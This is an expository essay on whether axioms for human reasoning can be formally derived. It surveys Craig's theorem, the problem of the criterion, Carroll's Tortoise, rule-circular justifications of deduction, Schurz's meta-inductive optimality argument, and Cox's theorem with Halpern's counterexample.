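# Can axioms for human reasoning be formally derived?

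## What a derivation of axioms for human reasoning would have to do

An axiom is a statement or rule that someone accepts as a starting point, without deriving it from anything else in the same system. Mathematicians organise whole subjects around axioms. For example, the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, follow from a few axioms about zero, successors, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of mathematical induction. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have hoped to find a similar set of axioms from which the way people reason, or what they value, would follow.

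It is not obvious how to arrive at such a set of axioms. The axioms might come from a formal derivation that a machine could carry out, or from informal judgement. In the informal method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts principles and verdicts on particular cases to each other until they agree.

### Axioms and rules, descriptive and normative

A rule of inference specifies which conclusions a reasoner may draw from which premises. One simple rule allows the step from "A and B" to "A". Without rules, axioms yield only themselves, so a system needs both. Any rule not derived from other rules is also a starting point, as an axiom is.

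Many people take "axiom" to mean something stronger. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) describes an older usage in which an axiom is a necessary truth that anyone who understands it thereby knows to be true. In *Axioms in Mathematical Practice*, Schlimm (2013) uses a wide range of historical examples to argue that axioms play many roles in mathematics and that describing them as self-evident truths is inadequate. The weaker definition suits the study of human reasoning better, since a person's starting point may be neither obvious nor true.

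Descriptive axioms are meant to capture how people in fact reason or choose, and normative axioms how they ought to. For example, "People generally believe what they seem to remember" is descriptive. Chisholm considers a normative counterpart, though he thinks it too generous as it stands: if it is evident to a person that she seems to remember something, then it is beyond reasonable doubt for her that it was so. For values, a familiar normative axiom is transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, ought to like A at least as much as C. Replacing "ought to like" with "does like" makes this a descriptive axiom, which an experiment could refute.

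An axiom can fail to describe how people reason and still be a norm for how they should reason. The economist Maurice Allais showed how in 1953 with two choices between gambles.

| Choice | Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Second | D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

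Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million, and both options in the second include an 89% chance of nothing. Apart from these shared parts, each choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million with a 1% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, changing what two options share should not change which one a person prefers, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Yet 17 of the 29 subjects in an experiment by Slovic and Tversky (1974) preferred A and D, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017). The sample was small, but other studies from the 1960s and 1970s confirmed the effect. Theorists no longer generally regard expected utility theory as an adequate description of choice, though many still defend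 it as a norm.

An axiom's normative standing can also be disputed. The completeness axiom requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that many theorists deny that rationality requires this, because they think rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually holds.

### Three things "deriving axioms" can mean

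Someone deriving axioms may want a set that implies every judgement in a given body of judgements and none outside it. She may instead want to show that a particular set is the right one, or to give a doubter a reason to accept it.

Generating a body of judgements does not show that a set of axioms is right, because other sets will always generate the same judgements. *What are the recursion theoretic properties of a set of axioms?* (Matos, 2014) reproduces a point from the philosopher Hilary Putnam: every theory, meaning every set of sentences closed under logical deduction, has infinitely many alternative sets of axioms. One of them is the trivial set in which every sentence of the theory is an axiom. Choosing one set therefore requires a further reason. A set of descriptive axioms might be chosen because it predicts judgements nobody has collected yet, or because it matches the way people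 actually reach their conclusions. Normative axioms would need some ground for thinking that people ought to reason that way. Even a set that is right in either sense may not persuade a doubter, if every argument for it starts from something she also doubts.

### Formal and informal methods

A formal method is a procedure whose steps are exact enough that a machine could carry them out or check them, given the inputs. The standard example is proof checking, which goes through a proof line by line and tests whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Putnam pointed out that without a procedure for recognising axioms, nobody could tell whether a sequence of formulas was a proof. An informal method leaves some steps to the user's judgement.

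A procedure can be formal at every step and still depend on inputs that someone chose by judgement. Suppose a program reads a record of choices and reports whether they break the independence axiom. It will report a violation for those 17 subjects only if whoever prepared the record described the outcomes purely as changes in wealth and assumed that the subjects believed the stated odds. If a subject regards "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as worse than plain "nothing", then B and D no longer have the same bad outcome, and the conflict with the axiom disappears. The program cannot determine which description is correct, because the description is part of its input.

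A more ambitious procedure would determine by exact steps which judgements to start from, what vocabulary to state them in and which logic to apply. Whether axioms for human reasoning can be formally derived may depend on whether a person or the procedure chooses these inputs. So it helps to ask which choices in any proposed method someone had to make by judgement before the formal steps could begin.

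Some philosophers would expect little of formal methods here. When a reader of the website AskPhilosophers assumed that philosophers treat deduction and the laws of thought as axioms, Stairs (2020) replied that philosophy has no single method, and that the questions a precise method can settle are mostly not the ones philosophers think about. That may well be true of the profession, but a precise method might still settle part of the question of whether axioms for human reasoning can be derived.

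### Why the existence of axioms is cheap

The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that any theory with a recursively enumerable set of axioms also has a decidable one. A set of sentences is recursively enumerable if a program could list its members, perhaps without ever finishing. It is decidable if a program could determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given sentence belongs to it. Some recursively enumerable sets are not decidable. Examples include the theorems of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", and, by Gödel's work, the theorems of any sufficiently strong consistent theory whose axioms a program could list. A program can list such theorems forever, but there is no general way to tell whether a particular sentence will ever appear.

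Proof checking requires decidable axioms. Craig obtained them from a list of sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on that a program can produce, by replacing the nth sentence with n copies of itself joined by "and". The new axioms are S₁, "S₂ and S₂", "S₃ and S₃ and S₃", and so on.

The new axioms have the same consequences as the old list, because a sentence and its repetition imply each other. They are also decidable. A candidate consisting of n copies of a single sentence is an axiom if that sentence matches the nth entry produced by the listing program, and otherwise it is not. Running the program as far as that entry always settles the question.

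Suppose a list of someone's judgements begins "promises bind", "pain is bad", "snow is white", and each new axiom repeats the nth judgement n times. "Pain is bad and pain is bad and pain is bad" is not one of the new axioms, because it has three copies and the third judgement is "snow is white". The number of copies tells us which position on the list to check. Without it, a search for "lying is wrong" on the original list might go on indefinitely.

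Requiring a finite set of axioms does not help much. In 1952 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that any recursively enumerable theory can have one, provided that the axioms may use additional predicates and, where the language includes identity, that the theory has only infinite models. In Zach's sketch of the proof, the new predicates make it possible to state a weak arithmetic in finitely many axioms, to define truth for the sentences of the original theory, and to identify which of those sentences are axioms. One further axiom is that all of the original axioms are true.

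Applying Craig's theorem to a person's beliefs requires strong assumptions. Ketland's proof in *Craig's Theorem* starts from a set that is both recursively enumerable and deductively closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows logically from its members. For the axioms to generate exactly what a person believes, her beliefs would have to be closed in this way, and real beliefs are not. People who accept the axioms of arithmetic do not believe every theorem of arithmetic, and most have never considered more than a few. Inconsistency is a further problem, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence. A person who believes a statement and, without noticing, its negation would count as believing everything. One could avoid assuming closure by taking her actual beliefs as a finite list. But a finite list is already decidable and can serve as its own set of axioms,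 so Craig's construction would be unnecessary.

Even where the assumptions hold, the resulting axioms explain nothing. Ketland quotes the philosopher Hartry Field, who called the construction "bizarre trickery" and objected that it does nothing to explain phenomena by a small number of basic principles. The axioms also can't be written down without first having the theory whose consequences are listed. Ketland notes that one could remove mental states, such as beliefs and desires, from a psychological theory by listing the consequences that don't mention them and applying the repetition trick to that list, but one would need the original theory to make the list. Matos adds that the axioms depend on the choice of listing program, since a different order gives different axioms, and he regards this as undesirable.

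Craig's construction therefore generates a body of judgements but does nothing else we might want from a derivation. It works equally well on foolish judgements and wise ones. Its axiom for the fifth judgement is that judgement repeated five times, which gives someone who doubts the judgement no reason to accept it. A useful derivation would need a way to tell good judgements from bad ones, and that requirement raises a much older difficulty.

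### The problem of the criterion

Chisholm illustrates the difficulty with an image from Descartes. Someone with a pile of apples can separate the good from the bad because she knows how a good apple looks and tastes. To sort her beliefs, she needs a good method. But to find out whether a method is good, she would have to see whether it picks out good beliefs, and for that she must already know which beliefs are good. Chisholm asks what we know and how we are to decide whether we know, and each question seems to need an answer to the other first. The same circle arises for values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* cites a version by the philosopher Michael DePaul that asks which actions are right and what the criteria of right action are.

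Chisholm distinguishes three responses. Methodists begin with a criterion and use it to decide which cases count as knowledge. Chisholm reads John Locke as a methodist because Locke held that credible beliefs must derive from sense experience. Particularists begin with cases they take themselves to know and work out criteria from those. Sceptics hold that neither question can be answered before the other, so neither can be answered. Chisholm objects that methodism starts from a sweeping generalisation and gives no reason for choosing that one. He adds that David Hume, applying Locke's criterion, rejected good beliefs along with bad ones and left people knowing little beyond their own present sensations.

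Chisholm sides with the particularists. On his account, we fit rules to cases we already know to be good or bad, as Aristotle did when he formulated the rules of the syllogism. But he concedes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". The particularist assumes the cases, the methodist assumes the criterion, and the sceptic assumes that neither question can be answered independently of the other and that questions that depend on each other in this way cannot be answered at all. The philosopher Robert Amico complained that this leaves particularism without independent support, which seems fair, since the reason Chisholm gives for it is that we do know many things. Chisholm later defended particularism on the ground that it at least lets epistemology make progress.

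Formal methods face the same choice between starting from cases and starting from criteria. A program that extracts axioms from a list of judgements starts from cases, as the particularist does, and someone has already sorted the good judgements from the bad. A proof that begins from conditions any rational person must satisfy follows the methodist, with those conditions as its criterion. One can also start with both cases and criteria and revise each in light of the other, as in reflective equilibrium. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some versions of this approach still beg the question against the sceptic because they start from beliefs about what is true.

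### Regress, circle and stopping point

A doubter can raise the same difficulty by asking for reasons one at a time. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, imagine a man who believes there is a snake under his bed because a neighbour told him that one had escaped. The neighbour heard it from the police, who heard it from the zoo. The doubter can ask why each source in this chain deserves trust. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus described the ways such a chain can go, in an argument that scholars trace to an obscure figure named Agrippa.

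The chain of reasons may continue forever, return to a reason already given, or stop at something accepted without a further reason. The sceptic rejects all three. An endless chain never reaches a source of support, and a circle uses the claim in doubt to support itself. A stopping point is arbitrary unless there is a reason to stop there, and that reason would extend the chain.

Each of these routes has defenders. Aristotle held that demonstration has to begin from things known without demonstration, and foundationalists have followed him in arguing that some beliefs are justified without support from others. Coherentists reply that we justify a whole system of beliefs by how well its parts fit together, and that a simple loop of reasons is only a degenerate case of this. Infinitists deny that an endless chain of reasons is as troublesome as it looks.

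By definition, an axiom is not derived from anything more basic in its own system, but the doubter is asking whether anything outside the system supports it. That question is hardest to answer for rules of inference, because anyone who argues for a rule must already use some rule to draw conclusions from premises.

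## Justifying basic rules of inference without assuming them

Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, published a short comic dialogue in 1895 about how much trouble a doubter can cause over one step of reasoning. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise takes two statements and a conclusion from a proof in Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
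- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles says that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise imagines a reader who accepts A and B but not a further statement, C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." He challenges Achilles to treat him as this reader and force him, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, and the Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written it down. Achilles then says that since the Tortoise accepts A, B and C, he must accept Z. The Tortoise asks why. Achilles can only answer that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this new conditional, D, but still not Z. Achilles protests that logic would force him to accept Z, and the Tortoise has him write that down as E. Months later the notebook holds more than a thousand steps, and the Tortoise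 expects several million more.

### A rule is not another premise

In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts every statement that Achilles writes down but never draws the conclusion, Z. Achilles goes wrong when he adds C, the statement that if premises A and B are true, Z must be true. He treats the inference from A and B to Z as one more thing to believe, but the Tortoise can agree with a statement of a rule without following it. Each conditional he accepts becomes another premise, and drawing a conclusion from the premises still requires applying a rule.

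Machines also need rules that are built in rather than stated. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, give the example of an old mechanical calculator, which adds using an algorithm that isn't stated anywhere inside it. A modern computer stores statements of rules in its programs, but it can act on them only because engineers built other rules into its hardware. Similarly, a proof checker can read any number of axioms from a file, but it needs built-in rules to draw inferences from them.

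Carroll did not spell out a moral, and nobody responded to the dialogue in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017). Philosophers have since made it a classic. It shows that axioms alone, however many there are, cannot capture how someone reasons. The rules of inference may still be justified, so the obvious next step is to look for an argument in their favour.

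### Arguments that use the rule they support

Modus ponens is the rule that allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Logicians usually justify it with the truth table for the material conditional, written A ⊃ B, which is a simplified "if ... then":

| A | B | A ⊃ B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Suppose that A and A ⊃ B are both true. According to the truth table for ⊃, if A and A ⊃ B are true, then B is true. So B is true. This last step uses modus ponens, because it infers the "then" part of a conditional from the conditional and its "if" part. The argument is rule-circular, meaning that it uses the rule it is meant to support, even though its conclusion is not among its premises.

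Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction is therefore in the same difficulty as induction, which philosophers had long thought harder to justify. She invented a bad rule, "modus morons", which allows the step from "B" and "if A then B" to "A". Someone using it would conclude from a wet street, and from the fact that rain makes streets wet, that it has rained, even if a burst pipe was responsible. Yet the rule has a supporting argument much like the one for modus ponens:

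1. Suppose that B and A ⊃ B are both true.
2. Then if B is true, A ⊃ B is true.
3. By the truth table, if A is true, then if B is true, A ⊃ B is true.
4. So A is true.

Line 2 is the "then" part of line 3, so modus morons lets us infer the "if" part, which is line 4. Objecting that this step is invalid assumes the answer, because the two arguments were supposed to settle which rule is valid.

In *Deviant Rules*, Bloch, Pleitz and colleagues answer Haack with methods from natural deduction, a style of logic that gives each logical word its own rules for introducing it and drawing conclusions from it. They deny that modus ponens and modus morons are on a par. By the truth table, if B is true, then A ⊃ B is true for any A. So someone who knows one truth can use modus morons to derive any statement at all, including the statement that modus morons is invalid. Modus ponens has no such result.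 Haack replies in *The Grounds of Logic* that she never thought modus morons was a good rule.

The difference is real but of limited help. To conclude that a rule is bad because it proves everything, a person has to reason with rules she already trusts. Ruling out one absurd competitor also does not establish modus ponens.

Michael Dummett suggested in 1973 that such arguments only need to explain deduction, not persuade anyone to accept it, because nobody seriously doubts deduction as a whole. An argument meant to persuade must use premises and steps that the listener already accepts, whereas an explanation can start from an agreed fact, such as that the street is wet, and work out why it is so. On this view, the truth-table argument is acceptable because it connects the validity of modus ponens with the meaning of "if", and a person who already reasons well can learn something from it.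 But an explanation of why a rule is valid presupposes that the rule is valid, so the argument can't be used to choose between rules.

Paul Boghossian defended some rule-circular arguments on stronger grounds in the early 2000s. He proposed that a person may rely on a rule without first defending it if having the relevant concept requires following that rule. On his view, someone who never moves from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" does not mean "if" by "if". A person who does understand "if" is therefore entitled to use modus ponens, even in an argument for modus ponens. Understanding "if" does not require reasoning by modus morons, so someone who uses that rule has no such entitlement.

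But some concepts come with bad rules. The logician Arthur Prior made up a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from "A", infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer "B". These rules let us go from "snow is white" to "snow is white tonk the moon is cheese", and then to "the moon is cheese". Both rules are part of the meaning of "tonk", but nobody should follow them. Boghossian responded by restricting the entitlement to concepts that are not defective. This excludes "tonk", but determining which concepts are defective again requires reasoning. In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch conclude that facts about meaning or possessing concepts cannot fundamentally explain why we are justified in using modus ponens.

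### The adoption problem

Someone who knows that a rule of inference is correct might still be unable to begin using it. Saul Kripke raised this problem in lectures in 1974, and Romina Birman, who then published as Padró, named it the adoption problem. Kripke was arguing against W. V. Quine's view that people can revise logic as they revise a scientific theory. Hilary Putnam had applied that view to quantum mechanics in the 1960s, proposing that the theory's success gives us reason to give up the classical laws for distributing "and" over "or". Kripke's *The Question of Logic* (2024), the published version of one of the lectures, argues that talk of "adopting" a logic in this way is incoherent, because people need logical principles to formulate and evaluate any formal system.

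His main example is universal instantiation, the step from a general statement to one of its cases. *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) adapts it as a dialogue. The Adopter is a reasonable, cooperative person who believes that all ravens are black but cannot see that this implies anything about a particular raven in a box. Someone then tells her that all universal statements imply each of their instances. She believes this but still does not know whether the raven in the box is black.

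To apply the principle, she would have to reason that all universal statements imply their instances, that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement, and that it therefore implies its instances. But this requires moving from a general statement to one of its cases, which she cannot do. If she could, she would not need the principle. No argument leads from her premises to "this raven is black" using only the rules she has, and Fairbank and Hlobil stress that this is not a prediction about psychology.

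The argument depends on the view that a person adopts a rule of inference by accepting a statement and then inferring from it what to do. Most critics reject some part of this view.

Devitt and Roberts think inference is a skill. An athlete can read instructions for the Fosbury Flop, a backwards high jump technique, and train until the movements become automatic. The instructions alone do not produce the skill, but it is rational to base the training on them. In their view, someone who accepts universal instantiation can likewise train until she reasons by it. Birman (2023), in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, excludes training because she requires that the person's only reason for her new practice be that she accepts the principle. Devitt and Roberts object that by this standard nobody could learn touch typing, or any other skill, from instructions.

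They seem right that people could acquire a rule this way. But training is a poor model for a derivation, because a coach has to correct the trainee's attempts case by case. The coach must already be able to make the inference to do that, and nothing in the accepted statement provides this correction.

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, find two gaps in the original argument. First, even if applying the rule involves an inference of the same kind, the person need not have had the ability to make such inferences beforehand. She might acquire that ability and the rule at the same time. Second, people often follow a rule without inferring anything from it. A woman who resolves to answer emails as soon as they arrive can do so without working out each time what her resolution requires. Some rule-following has to be like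 this, because if every inference required a prior inference about what the rule permits, nobody could ever make one.

They then offer a different version of the problem. Birman's character Harry has some grasp of "all". He can look at a tray and judge that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he does not infer anything about particular cases from general statements. Any statement of universal instantiation that he hears will itself contain "all" or an equivalent. If he understands the word in his old way, he cannot learn a new practice from the statement. If his understanding already committed him to the practice, he is learning something about his own concept, not adopting a new rule. Boghossian and Wright extend this to every logical word that a speaker cannot define in terms of others.

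Their version seems harder to escape, but it still allows for other ways of learning a concept. *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (2025), a master's thesis from Amsterdam, proposes that a person could learn what "all" means by playing a game of seeking and finding. As with the high jump, she would learn by doing something rather than by accepting a statement.

The problem may also affect only a few rules. According to Fairbank and Hlobil, Suki Finn holds that people cannot adopt universal instantiation or modus ponens but can adopt all other logical principles. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that the regress does not arise for the rules at stake in real debates about revising logic. In their view, a person who speaks a language can already substitute words into a pattern and reason conditionally, and needs nothing more to adopt those rules. So a fairly small set of abilities might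 be enough to adopt the rest of logic from written rules, though a person must have those abilities before the formal steps can begin.

In two 2008 essays, *No Universally Compelling Arguments* and *Created Already in Motion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly claims that an argument changes a mind only if something in that mind responds to it. Like the Tortoise, a mind with no disposition to believe B after accepting "A" and "if A then B" will not come to believe B. Nor will a mind with no disposition to respond to moral considerations acquire one by hearing a moral argument. We therefore cannot expect a proof about logic or values to persuade every possible reasoner. This does not show that all starting points are equally good, since an argument can be sound even if some possible mind ignores it.

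### Hume's circle

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify it. In Huber's restatement, in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, we would need a good argument that induction usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. No deductive argument from what we know so far can establish this, because the claim also covers cases we know nothing about. An inductive argument would rely on the induction it is meant to justify. Nelson Goodman answered with a form of reflective equilibrium.

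Huber thinks Hume's requirement is too narrow, because we might instead be able to prove that induction is a means to some end. Hans Reichenbach gave such a proof around 1940 for a method called the straight rule. If m of the n events so far have been of a certain type, the rule is to conjecture that the long-run frequency is m/n. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, for example, the conjecture is 0.6. If the frequency of heads approaches a limit, so will these conjectures, and if there is no limit, no rule could lead us to one. The proof uses only deduction and some mathematics.

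The weakness of Reichenbach's proof is that many other rules approach the limit too. Huber considers the rule that estimates the limit as (m + 5)/n. It gives 0.65 after the 100 tosses, but the extra 5 matters less and less as n grows. The proof gives no reason to prefer either rule at any particular time, yet people make decisions after a finite number of tosses. Huber replies that the proof is only meant to connect a means with an end, and that other rules may suit other ends.

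Huber also justifies deduction by induction. In every case where we can check both the premises and the conclusion, inferences that follow the classical rules have never led from true premises to a false conclusion, so by induction they never do. He denies that this is circular, since each method supports the other relative to a different end. But he does not claim to justify the two together, and someone who doubted both would have no starting point.

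### Schurz's optimality argument

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, develops Reichenbach's approach in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). His argument is the strongest candidate for a non-circular formal justification of induction. He tries to prove that a certain inductive strategy will do nearly as well as the best available alternative, whatever the world is like, but not that induction will succeed.

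The setting is a prediction game. In each round, every player forecasts the next event, which is coded as a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A player's score for the round is 1 minus her loss, which can be the distance between forecast and event. A forecast of 0.7 earns 0.7 points if it rains. There are m rivals, who may use any method they like, including statistics or clairvoyance. Another player, the meta-inductivist, sees the rivals' current forecasts and past scores. She applies induction to the methods rather than directly to the events.

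She can do very badly by copying whoever is ahead. Suppose there are two rivals, and in every round the one she copies is wrong and the other is right. If the rivals take turns in the lead, each scores half the available points and she scores nothing.

Schurz's meta-inductivist instead averages the forecasts, weighting each rival by how far that rival's past score exceeds her own. Rivals who have done worse than she has get no weight. Suppose that after ten rounds she has 6 points and the position is this:

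| Rival | Points so far | Lead over her | Weight | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 7 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| Cal | 5 | none | 0 | 0.1 |

Her forecast is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. If it rains, she has 6.7 points, Ann 8.9 and Ben 7.3. Ann is then 2.2 points ahead of her and Ben is 0.6 ahead of her, so Ann's weight rises to about 0.79.

Let s(n) be the meta-inductivist's average score per round after n rounds, and let best(n) be the average score of the most successful rival at that point. Then, for any sequence of events and any behaviour by the rivals,

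s(n) ≥ best(n) − √(m/n).

After n rounds with m rivals, her shortfall is at most √(m/n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. With three rivals, this bound is 0.1 after 300 rounds and 0.01 after 30,000.

The proof, which comes from the mathematical theory of sequential prediction, uses the sum of the squares of the rivals' leads in points, with negative leads counted as zero. When a lead changes from L to L + r in a round, its square changes by at most 2Lr + r². The 2Lr terms add up to zero or less because the meta-inductivist weights the rivals by their leads and the loss from an averaged forecast is never greater than the average of the losses. Each r² is at most 1, since nobody can gain more than a point on her in one round. The sum of squares therefore grows by at most m per round, reaching at most mn after n rounds. So no single lead can exceed √(mn) points, or √(m/n) per round.

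The argument so far does not favour ordinary induction about events over clairvoyance, so Schurz adds a second step. Inductive methods such as those of science have predicted better than their rivals up to now, so the meta-inductivist has reason to give them most of the weight. This step uses past success as a guide to the future, but Schurz thinks it avoids Hume's circle because the first step has already justified doing so at the level of methods.

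### What the optimality argument takes for granted

The bound is relative to the rivals' performance, so if they all guess at random, the meta-inductivist will do about as badly as they do. She also needs access to their forecasts and records, and must be allowed to give intermediate forecasts such as 0.7. If each player could only answer yes or no, an adversary could arrange for her to be wrong every time, so Schurz has to treat that case separately.

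The number of rivals must also be finite, because the approach fails against infinitely many, as Eckhart Arnold pointed out in 2010. If the pool contains, for every finite pattern of rainy and dry days, a rival who predicts that pattern, then after any number of days some rival has a perfect record. But for any strategy the meta-inductivist uses, there is a sequence of weather on which she averages at most half a point a day, so she can never be sure of closing the gap. Schurz can reply that real people only have finitely many methods available. A large finite pool is still a problem in practice, because with 1,000 rivals the bound is uninformative until more than 1,000 rounds have passed.

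Tom Sterkenburg, who examined the argument in 2019 and 2020, thinks it comes remarkably close to justifying induction, with qualifications. It justifies staying with induction for now, but not as a permanent policy. It has to assume that there is something like a single scientific method with a better record than its rivals. Since people keep inventing new methods, he thinks Schurz needs a notion of optimality that covers a growing pool of them.

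The proof also relies on deductive logic and mathematics, so it cannot help someone who shares Carroll's or Haack's doubts. Schurz regards rule-circular arguments as worthless and offers an optimality argument for logic too. He argues that classical logicians can translate the main non-classical logics into classical logic by adding operators to the language. For example, some logicians deny that "it will rain tomorrow or it will not" is true today, because the matter is still open. A classical logician can accept that sentence and still express these logicians' point by denying "it is settled that it will rain, or it is settled that it will not". If every such translation works, someone who chooses classical logic loses nothing the alternatives could express.

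This is a good reason for someone choosing between logics to choose the classical one. But she has to follow the proof that the translations work, and then infer from "if they work, classical logic is optimal" that it is optimal. That last inference uses modus ponens, and the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue would ask Achilles to write it down as another premise.

Someone also has to choose how to score the forecasts. Suppose a river floods on one day in ten. One forecaster always says 0, and another always says 0.3. If the loss is the distance between forecast and event, their average losses are 0.1 and 0.34, so the first forecaster does better. If errors on dry days count for only a twentieth as much, because a missed flood is much worse than a false alarm, the losses become 0.1 and about 0.08, and the second does better. Schurz's bound holds under either scoring rule, but the forecaster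 the meta-inductivist ends up following depends on the rule.

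## Deriving probability and utility axioms from conditions on rational belief and choice

A flood forecast expresses how strongly the forecaster believes that a flood is coming. When she counts a missed flood as far worse than a false alarm, she is judging what outcomes are worth. Probability theory has axioms for degrees of belief, and expected utility theory has axioms for choices between uncertain outcomes. Several mathematicians and economists have tried to derive probabilities and utilities from simpler conditions on a rational person's beliefs or choices.

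These derivations use representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose beliefs or choices meet certain conditions can be described by a certain numerical model. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and tea to water. We can number each drink by counting the drinks on the list, including itself, that she likes no more than that drink. Tea gets 3, coffee 2 and water 1, so the drink she prefers always has the higher number. The same method works for any finite list if her preferences are complete and transitive. If she preferred water to tea instead, no numbers would fit, because tea's number would have to be both higher and lower than water's.

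A machine could check this proof, but the proof gives no reason why anyone's preferences should be transitive. The numbers show only the order of the options, so 300, 2 and 1 would describe the same ranking. Stronger conditions give more informative numbers.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox set out to derive the rules of probability without mentioning bets or frequencies. He began with a person who finds statements more or less plausible in the light of what she knows. Write pl(A | C) for the plausibility of A given C. In the version that Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, sets out, the main conditions are:

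- Each plausibility is a single real number.
- The plausibility of "not A" given C depends only on the plausibility of A given C.
- The plausibility of "A and B" given C depends only on pl(B | C) and pl(A | B and C).

The last condition fits the way people often think about two events together. To judge how likely it is that it will rain and the match will be cancelled, someone can ask how likely rain is, and then how likely a cancellation is if it rains. A function F combines the two answers. Cox assumed that F can be differentiated twice, but not that it is multiplication.

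He then worked out the plausibility of "A and B and C", given D, in two ways. Let x = pl(A | B and C and D), y = pl(B | C and D) and z = pl(C | D). One can first combine y and z to get the plausibility of "B and C", and then bring in x. Or one can first combine x and y to get the plausibility of "A and B" given C and D, and then bring in z. Both routes lead to the same statement, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

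This is a functional equation, an equation whose unknown is a function. It means that F is associative, as multiplication is: 2 × (3 × 4) equals (2 × 3) × 4. Cox showed that under his assumptions every solution is multiplication on some scale. There is a function g, which converts plausibilities to a new scale, such that g(F(x, y)) = g(x) × g(y). If P stands for the converted plausibility, the product rule of probability follows:

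P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

A similar argument about "not" shows that one can choose the scale so that P(A | C) and P(not A | C) add up to 1.

The conversion matters because Cox's conditions do not require plausibilities to be probabilities. Suppose a person's plausibilities are the squares of probabilities, so that she gives heads on a fair coin 0.25. Her plausibilities for heads and tails add to 0.5, but she meets all of Cox's conditions, and taking square roots turns her numbers into probabilities.

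### Halpern's counterexample

Cox's two routes establish the equation only for values of x, y and z that come from the person's own judgements, but his solution requires the equation to hold for all values in a continuous range. A person who considers finitely many possibilities assigns only finitely many plausibilities, which leaves gaps in that range. Halpern used these gaps to construct a counterexample to Cox's theorem.

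It has twelve possibilities, in four groups of three. Each possibility has a weight, and its plausibility is normally its share of the weight. The one exception is that when the person considers the whole fourth group, a tiny amount δ moves from that group's first possibility to its second. The table gives the weights within each group but omits the powers of ten that Halpern uses to separate the groups.

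| Group | Weights | First, given first or second | First or second, given the group | First, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F has to combine the third and fourth columns into the fifth. Take x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19. Combining y and z first gives 5/19 (second row), and combining x with 5/19 gives (3 − δ)/19 (fourth row). Combining x and y first gives 3/11 (first row), and combining 3/11 with z gives 3/19 (third row). The results differ, so F is not associative, and Halpern proves that no change of scale turns these plausibilities into probabilities. Yet they meet Cox's conditions, and F is even smoother than Cox required. The person never contradicts herself, because no chain of her judgements has the values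 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in that order.

Several extra conditions repair the proof. The logician Jeff Paris assumed that chains of judgements come arbitrarily close to every triple of values between 0 and 1. This works, but it requires infinitely many possibilities, which one can supply by imagining an endless series of fair coin tosses alongside the events of interest. Paris did not find the assumption appealing. Halpern thinks it more reasonable to assume that one measure of belief, with the same F, applies across all the subjects a person might consider. Both repairs exclude anyone whose beliefs come in only a few grades, such as "impossible", "unlikely", "likely" and "certain".

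Another option is to require F to be associative for all numbers. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern acknowledges that Cox had recognised the need for this assumption, and withdraws his earlier criticism on that point. But he considers the assumption strong, and for a single finite domain it is hard to see why F should be associative at values that no belief takes. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) adds a separate axiom to exclude cases like Halpern's.

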